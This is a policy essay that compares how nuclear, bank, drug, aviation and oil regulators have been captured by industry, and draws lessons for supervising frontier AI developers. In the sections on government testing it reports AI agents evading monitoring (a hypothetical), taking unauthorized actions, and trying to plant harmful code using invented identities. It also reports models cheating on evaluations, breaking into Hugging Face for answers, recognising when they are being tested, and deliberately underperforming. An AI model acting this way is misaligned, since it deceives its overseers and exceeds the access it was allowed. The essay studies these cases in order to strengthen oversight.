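The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while acid ate into the reactor lid. In April 2000 the operator recorded rust-coloured deposits on the lid. NRC inspectors had access to the record but did not follow it up. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through such lids, drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by 31 December. The operator offered to shut it in mid-February instead, and the NRC agreed.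 In March 2002 workers found the hole in the lid.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the operator money. The commission's chairman rejected that conclusion. The operator had also given the NRC misleading information about its earlier inspections. Either way, rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed the outcome, because officials at headquarters made the decision. Protections against deference to the operator have to cover the managers who decide what to do with inspectors' findings.

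### What bank examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is probably a closer model for AI, because most of what matters in a bank is in its records and computers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Examiners spend much of their time reading the companies' reports, some of which arrive daily. They also meet managers regularly and can ask them how they became comfortable with a particular decision.

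An examiner who finds a weakness usually begins by confidentially warning the bank to fix it. If the bank is slow, the Fed can draw up an informal agreement with it, then issue a public order, impose fines or remove executives. The early steps are secret, which encourages bankers to be candid but also prevents outsiders from noticing when supervisors hold back.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

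Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's performance. It found that examiners had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. But they had found many of its problems, and it had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In the summer of 2022 they downgraded its management and started work on an informal agreement. They also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they had done so or delivered the agreement.

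Barr thought the supervisors had been too slow to act and too intent on gathering more evidence and reaching a consensus. Staff told his team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. He traced this partly to a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and to the way the Fed had applied it. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was hurried and that a single board member had directed it. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, separately found that the Fed had not escalated its warnings in time.

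David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, had found a similar reluctance at the New York Fed in 2009, when it asked him to examine its work before the financial crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred to bankers and were afraid to contradict their own superiors.

A supervisor of AI could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose examiners tell a developer in March that its agents can evade internal monitoring. The developer promises a fix but releases two new models over the summer, and in October the examiners are still collecting evidence. The law could prevent this by setting a time limit. If a developer had not fixed a serious problem within, for example, 60 days, the agency would have to issue an order or explain in writing to an outside reviewer why it had not issued one.

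Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to take specific steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. These automatic triggers depend on measurements, and they did little good at Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital figures looked healthy almost until it failed. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety. A time limit on unanswered warnings doesn't need one, although examiners might respond by issuing fewer warnings.

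### Drug companies' fees and the FDA's deadlines

Governments often charge an industry for its inspectors. The best-studied case is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold in the United States. In the 1980s it typically took more than two years to review a new drug, which angered both manufacturers and patients. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies user fees and hire hundreds of extra reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to finish most reviews of new drugs in ten months, or six for drugs that promise a major improvement. Entirely new compounds get an extra two months at the start.

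A drug application with clinical data cost a company about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and companies also pay annual fees for drugs already on the market. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and nearly half of its total budget. A company pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so no single approval earns the agency anything. The industry's influence comes from the renewal process, because Congress has to reauthorize the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies beforehand.

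Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched up in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving its most serious warning label, compared with drugs it approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

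FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. The researchers stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study was an experiment, and reviews that run up to a deadline may tend to involve harder cases.

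Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the fee programme had also saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that were later withdrawn had taken no more than 56,000. On those figures, the deadlines were worth having even if Carpenter was right about them. The same calculation might not favour fast reviews of AI models. A dangerous drug mostly harms people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm many people who never used it.

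The evidence therefore casts more doubt on the conditions attached to the fees than on the fees themselves. An agency that reviewed AI models might need deadlines to keep it from dawdling, but missing one should not count as approval. Nor should the companies that pay help to negotiate the deadlines. Compared with other regulators, the FDA's funding is unusual mainly in how often it lapses:

| Regulator | Main source of money | Who can cut it off |
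|---|---|---|
| NRC | Fees on nuclear operators, which cover nearly all of its budget | Congress, each year |
| Federal Reserve | Its own income, plus charges on large banks | Nobody, without a change in the law |
| FDA (human drugs) | Drug companies' fees, about two-thirds | Congress, each year; the fees also lapse unless it renews them every five years |
| EU AI Office | The EU's general budget | EU governments and the European Parliament, each year |

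### Europe's AI Office

The AI Office already has many of the powers that Wills describes. According to the European Commission, a company that realizes it is building one of the most advanced models must report the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

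The office plans to escalate gradually. Its preferred first step is a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer handles risks. It held such talks for a year before its new powers began, and the Commission wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August". WSGR notes that the office may use its formal powers if a dialogue doesn't settle its concerns. If a developer makes promises during formal talks, the AI Act also lets the Commission make them legally binding. A promise to add a safeguard could then become enforceable without a long legal dispute.

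Before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably start with priority issues, such as safety and security, that were widespread among providers. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it gained the power to do so, which is quick for a new regulator. But such requests are the mildest of its formal powers, and the test will be how it responds when a developer's answers are unsatisfactory.

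Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the advocacy group SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to act before a major incident. She also wanted it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, partly because only about 35 people work on enforcement.

If they all worked on ten leading developers, each developer would have between three and four supervisors. The Fed's teams for the largest banks were about five times that size. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. With 160, the office could assign 16 people to each of ten developers, about as many as in the Fed's teams, if they had no other work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting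 as enforcement began.

Europe could pay for a larger office by charging developers, as it already charges very large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act. That fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar fee would work poorly for AI, because a developer can spend tens of billions of dollars on new models without making a profit. It would be better to base the fee on revenue or spending on computing.

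### Proposals for the United States

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law with some of the same features. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in developers, speed limits, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits aim to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

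The November outline differs considerably from the bill Anthropic circulated in October. The October draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Officials could rarely prove that about a model still in training. The November outline would let them act earlier. It would also make federal law mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are woefully inadequate, nevertheless agreed with both of these points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

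Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access like that of employees. In principle they resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, and they may learn things that a visiting auditor would not. But Anthropic invited them and could end the arrangement, whereas a nuclear operator cannot remove an NRC inspector. A law would have to say who employs the evaluators and to whom they report, because evaluators who work for the developer or can report only to its managers are in effect another internal safety team.

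Some critics object to who is making the proposal. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A rule that slows every developer might well benefit the company in the lead. Congress therefore has good reason to write the speed limit without Anthropic's help, but the objection doesn't justify rejecting one altogether.

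Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation, but that the White House may resist it.

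A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would also cover only a few well-resourced developers. These developers would make confidential disclosures to the federal government, which could go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or release. ARI writes that government is "never replaced as the central regulatory authority".

| Arrangement | What officials or evaluators can see | Who can stop a model (or a reactor) |
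|---|---|---|
| NRC | Whatever regular employees can, every day | The agency |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | The European Commission |
| Wills | Documents, staff and meetings, continuously | The supervisors |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Much of what employees can, through embedded evaluators | The government |
| ARI | Confidential disclosures | The government, through the courts |

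Requiring a court's permission to halt a model protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it takes time. As a compromise, the agency could halt a model briefly, perhaps for two weeks, but would need a judge's approval to extend the halt. Developers would get the hearing that Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5, and a dangerous model would not stay online while the public waited for a lawsuit.

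*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create an expert agency with a much wider remit. The agency would require safety testing, promote competition and protect people's data. "Regulatory debt" is the paper's term for what builds up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technologies instead of passing suitable ones. One of its examples is the use of export controls against Anthropic. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking.

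They also doubt that an industry body could do the job without the backing of federal law and a public agency. Some developers object even to an industry body. Ramzanali and Lenhart note a report that Mark Zuckerberg privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument against improvised regulation is persuasive, and what happened to Fable 5 supports it. The agency's wide remit is harder to defend. Wills warns against this kind of growth because officials who handle thousands of privacy complaints may have little time for rare catastrophes. Many more industries would also lobby a broad agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart could answer that AI depends on data, cloud computing and search engines, which a narrow agency would have no power to examine. Congress could partly address both concerns by giving frontier supervision its own staff and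 budget within a larger agency.

### Pay, and the usual protections

A supervisor needs staff whom developers would also like to hire. Most American civil servants are on a general pay scale whose maximum was about $197,000 in 2026. Thomas's budget for an industry-funded body assumed $1 million per engineer, about five times as much. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries.

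Government doesn't have to match these sums. Wills thinks the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will attract some talented people. Congress has also exempted the main financial regulators from the general pay scale, and could do the same for an AI agency. Paying 160 people an average of $400,000 would cost $64 million a year. That is little compared with what developers spend, but politicians may be reluctant to defend salaries as high as the president's.

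A cooling-off period limits where an agency's staff can work after they leave. Since 2005, a senior examiner of an American bank has had to wait a year after leaving the government before working for that bank, but she may join its competitor the next day. A ban on joining any frontier developer would be harder to avoid. However, machine-learning engineers have few other comparable employers, and many would refuse a job that might be followed by a year without work.

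The agency could pay departing inspectors to wait a year before joining a developer. If 24 of its 160 staff left each year and it paid each one $300,000 during the ban, it would spend $7.2 million a year. The delay would greatly help protect secrets, since much of what an inspector knows about a model is out of date after a year. It would do less to prevent inspectors from being lenient, because they could still look forward to a job with a developer.

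Recruits from developers bring the opposite problem, because many own shares in their old employer. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that could affect their own investments. A former Anthropic engineer can sell her shares on the stock market, but a recruit from a private developer may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until then, the agency would have to keep that recruit away from the company they know best.

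Rotation is inexpensive, but it has drawbacks when there are only a few developers. If an inspector needs six months to learn how a company works, she spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning, but only a tenth of a five-year one. She also takes what she knows about Google to her next posting at OpenAI. Wills's article lists rotation at least every five years among the possible safeguards, along with reviews that examine one issue at several companies at once. Such reviews may suit AI better, because a team that compared how five developers monitor their agents would soon notice if a colleague had become too lenient with one developer, and inspectors could stay in their postings.

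Secure funding and fixed terms are supposed to protect an agency's leaders from political punishment. The Federal Reserve had its own income, yet its staff still felt pressure to go easy on banks, so secure funding doesn't guarantee strict supervision. Fixed terms help only if officials are allowed to finish them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission four years before his term ended. A developer that cannot persuade an agency's head may therefore try to persuade the president. Congress could at least require the president to publish the reasons for a dismissal, and assign decisions about individual models to career staff, whose removal would take more steps.

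## When the regulator depends on the company for its tests

An agency can have strong legal powers and still not know what it is approving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can keep a new aircraft out of service by refusing to certify its design. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes, because it relied on Boeing to explain how the software worked.

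### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff certify that its product meets the rules. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit. Boeing chose the engineers, known as authorized representatives, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 people, overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen.

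The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to CBS News, a training requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. The FAA was more likely to require the training if it regarded MCAS as a new system.

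Congressional investigators later pieced together what Boeing knew and the FAA did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed at a meeting not to present MCAS as a new function outside the company. The minutes record that an authorized representative concurred.
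- In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at low speeds, using data from a single sensor. An authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation but did not relay them to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported.
- Also in 2016, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version.

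On both flights the sensor failed, and MCAS pushed the nose down again and again until the pilots lost control.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if MCAS wasn't changed, according to Good Morning America. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came four months after the first. By then the FAA had its own evidence of the danger, so dependence on Boeing explains only part of its failure.

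The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In one case, specialists thought that fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but managers sided with Boeing.

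### Why the FAA still delegates

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and other reviewers judged the system more favorably. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that delegation worked and should continue. Congress had allowed the practice since 1950, and flying became very safe over that period. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls delegation nearly universal in manufacturing.

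The best argument for delegation is that the government lacks the staff to do without it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Many of the tasks are also routine. An engineer who has checked seat fittings for twenty years will probably check them better than a newly hired official, and a mistake would be fairly easy to spot. MCAS was a poor candidate for delegation because it was new, it could crash the aircraft, and close scrutiny would make it much more expensive for Boeing.

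In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each authorized representative and give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

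These changes have helped somewhat. In February 2024, a panel created by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had made interference harder, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate.

### How government testers get a frontier model

American and British officials need a developer's agreement to see a frontier model at all, so they depend on developers at an earlier stage than the FAA depended on aircraft manufacturers. Unlike the FAA, they do not certify the product, so they have no certification to delegate.

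CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House was urging it to, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. (The centre is now called CAISSI, after the president's preference for "super intelligence".)

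NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because, if a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, they learn little about how it could help someone who got round the refusal. Testers can also evaluate models in classified facilities.

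AISI, the British institute, has had even closer access at times. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

The time testers get varies widely. Some outside evaluators have had no access before a release, others less than a week, and a few more than 20 working days. The June executive order allows a window of up to 30 days, which ends when a developer shares its model with other trusted partners. That may happen before the public release, which some news reports give as the end of the window. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted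 14. If testers need a week to set up and another to write their report, a 30-day window leaves 16 days for testing, and a 14-day window leaves none.

The White House order concerns only hacking ability, so a model's ability to help make a pathogen would not bring it under the order. The order leaves the rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure to the testing framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration decided to show that framework only to participating companies.

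There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and foreign governments could learn what American officials worry about. But publishing the terms of access would not help a hacker, and those terms determine whether a tester who finds something frightening may tell anyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’*, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

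### What AISI found, and lost sight of

AISI's tests have repeatedly found problems that developers would not have wanted to announce. The UK government reported in December 2025 that, after two years of testing, AISI had found that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested remained vulnerable.

In late July 2026, AISI ran agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 hacking tests. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and made up identities to win over a maintainer, who refused to accept it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, so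 the results show what the models could do, but not how often an ordinary customer's agent would do it. Only the developers have enough records of ordinary use to measure that.

Anthropic then declined to let AISI test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before the launch on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organizations did get access. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic itself reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. AISI could not check that improvement before the launch.

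There is no public evidence that Anthropic excluded AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 to punish it for bad publicity. There were other possible reasons. Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organizations, and it had paused some outside hacking tests after the July incident, in which AISI's own test had let an agent loose on real people. But AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction, and it also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Even so, the episode showed that a developer can exclude a government tester from a release without explaining why.

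Even with access, testers can misread a model. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score may not mean the model has the skill being tested. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the organization running it. A model that can do this might behave better when it detects that officials are testing it.

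A model might also hide its abilities. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another tried ten ways to catch them. Studying the models' answers didn't reliably catch them. Briefly retraining the models brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made them hard to tell apart from the underperforming ones. Testers can use this method only if the developer lets them retrain its model.

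Independent testers outside government have similar trouble. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, the nonprofit METR published an inconclusive evaluation of the model's ability to act autonomously, and the only other independent results concerned biology, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

### Computing, staff and test questions

Testers usually limit how much computing an agent can use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast AI seems to be progressing. An attacker willing to spend $10,000 running an agent on a break-in may get much further than testers who stop at $100. If a developer supplies the computing for free, the amount it provides partly determines the test result.

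CAISI cannot easily afford its own tests. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, its budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

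A small staff also needs help writing tests. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks for government agencies, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale has sold training data to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of it. The test may be excellent, but someone without those ties should check whether it is too easy. In July NIST, CAISI's parent agency, launched a platform that grades models on data reserved for that purpose (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Because developers never see the questions, they can't train their models on them.

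In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, goes further and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an exaggeration, given AISI's work, but the description fits most of what the public can read about a new American model.

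### Who may publish

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the instruction followed growing concern about misuse of advanced models. In this case the government, rather than a developer, kept the evidence from the public. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

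The pause had exceptions. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July CAISI published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Americans can therefore read their government's findings about some Chinese models, but they have to rely on Britain for recent government tests of American ones.

### Powers that would reduce the dependence

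| What testers lack | Power that would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | A legal duty to provide models before release or wide internal use | More people who could leak or steal a model |
| Time | A minimum testing period, which pauses while the developer owes answers | Delays to useful models |
| The right version | A right to test the final model with and without safeguards, and to retrain it | Developers keep changing models after release |
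| Computing | A public computing budget, funded by a compulsory levy | Costs may rise with each generation |
| Staff | Pay outside the normal civil service scale | Developers can still offer more |
| Independent tests | Government-owned questions that developers never see | Officials must keep writing new ones |
| Freedom to publish | A deadline for publishing results, minus details that would help attackers | Officials may remove too much |

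Security is the most serious objection to wider access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that wider access could lead to intellectual property theft and let adversaries manipulate models or turn them into weapons. Testing on the developer's computers lowers the risk of theft but lets the developer watch the testers. Testing in a secure government facility avoids this, but officials would need to protect the model as well as the developer would. Officials could check that they had tested the right model by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights with that of the released version.

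Britain's AI minister has not ruled out a law on pre-release testing. Such a law could give AISI a right of access like the EU AI Office's. eWeek notes that it would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also the agent built from it, with its tools and internet connection. Testing only the model might miss the behaviour AISI saw in July.

The right to demand evidence would not have been enough in Boeing's case. The FAA could have asked for the results of the 2012 simulator test, but nobody there knew they existed. Developers should therefore have to disclose any internal result that suggests a serious danger, even if no regulator asks for it, just as Congress now requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. Their safety staff should also be able to call a government tester without asking a manager first.

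## Governments that have their own stake in AI

All the powers that would make testers less dependent on developers would go to a government. But a government can also be a poor judge of safety if it promotes an industry, buys from it, owns part of it or collects money from it. The United States has twice broken up an agency that combined one of these roles with regulating safety.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

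Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the nuclear programme from the army. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging them to build reactors and making sure the reactors were safe.

The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advisers' letter. Congress responded in 1957 by making such advice public. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

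The AEC also kept quiet about how bad an accident could be. A study it published in 1957 estimated that the worst case would kill about 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, the estimate rose to about 45,000. The AEC did not release the update until 1973.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC did not have to answer for how many reactors companies built. However, most of its staff came from the AEC and kept their old habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work.

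Separation can also make a regulator too cautious, because the regulator takes the blame for accidents and gets little credit for cheap electricity. Critics of the NRC have long complained of slow, expensive licensing. In 2024 Congress told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An AI regulator that considered only safety might likewise undervalue a model that speeds up drug research. Congress could address this by including benefits in the legal standard the regulator applies, without asking it to promote the industry.

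### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs. It brought in about $13 billion in a typical year, but had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

Some of its staff were also too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with industry contacts. A 2010 report on an office in Louisiana described an inspector who found no violations in four inspections of a company's platforms while he was negotiating for a job with that company.

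On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 workers. The well leaked for 87 days. Shortly before the explosion, the crew had misread a test of whether cement had sealed the well. The federal Minerals Management Service (MMS) had no rule that required this test or explained how to do it.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster put most of the blame on the companies' management, but it found that the pursuit of revenue had crowded out safety at the MMS. It also found that the agency's budget and expertise had fallen behind as companies drilled in deeper water, and that the industry had resisted stricter rules.

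By October 2011 the department had divided the MMS into a revenue office, a leasing bureau and a safety bureau, so inspectors no longer worked for managers who also had to bring in money. But all three bodies still answered to the interior secretary, who answered to a president who might want more drilling. The commission had recommended a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but Congress did not create one. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau had made little progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

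### The Commerce Department's several jobs

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose traditional job is to help American business. Thomas writes that the department "leans pro-industry". He would still build his proposed AI supervisor there, because he expects any agency's attitude to change with the party in power.

A July 2025 executive order put the Commerce Department in charge of a programme to sell American AI abroad. If CAISI, which is part of the department, found a serious danger in a model, it would report to a secretary who was also responsible for finding foreign customers for that model. The AEC's leaders had much the same conflict, because they had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

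Commerce also runs the export controls on advanced chips, which exist to protect national security. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Under such a deal, the government earns more when its security officials approve more sales, an arrangement uncomfortably close to the one at the MMS.

### Shares in technology companies

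By June 2026 the federal government owned shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It often received the shares in return for money that the companies had expected as grants. Its best-known holding is the 9.9 percent of Intel that it acquired for $8.9 billion in August 2025. In May 2026 the administration committed $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum firms, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*.

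None of these companies is a frontier developer, but on 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, and Altman suggested that other developers do the same (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). Anthropic was not in talks about a stake, according to The Statesman's *Explained*.

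Tom's Hardware noted that news of OpenAI's talks came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The timing looks bad, but Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, long before the delay.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September. A safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $7 billion on paper, 700 times CAISI's annual budget.

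The US government already has a financial interest in AI developers because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. But it taxes all of them, so it gains little when one American company takes customers from another. A stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to treat Anthropic more harshly. If every leading developer gave the government the same percentage stake, as Altman suggested, it would have less reason to favour one of them, but it would have a new reason to protect them all from start-ups.

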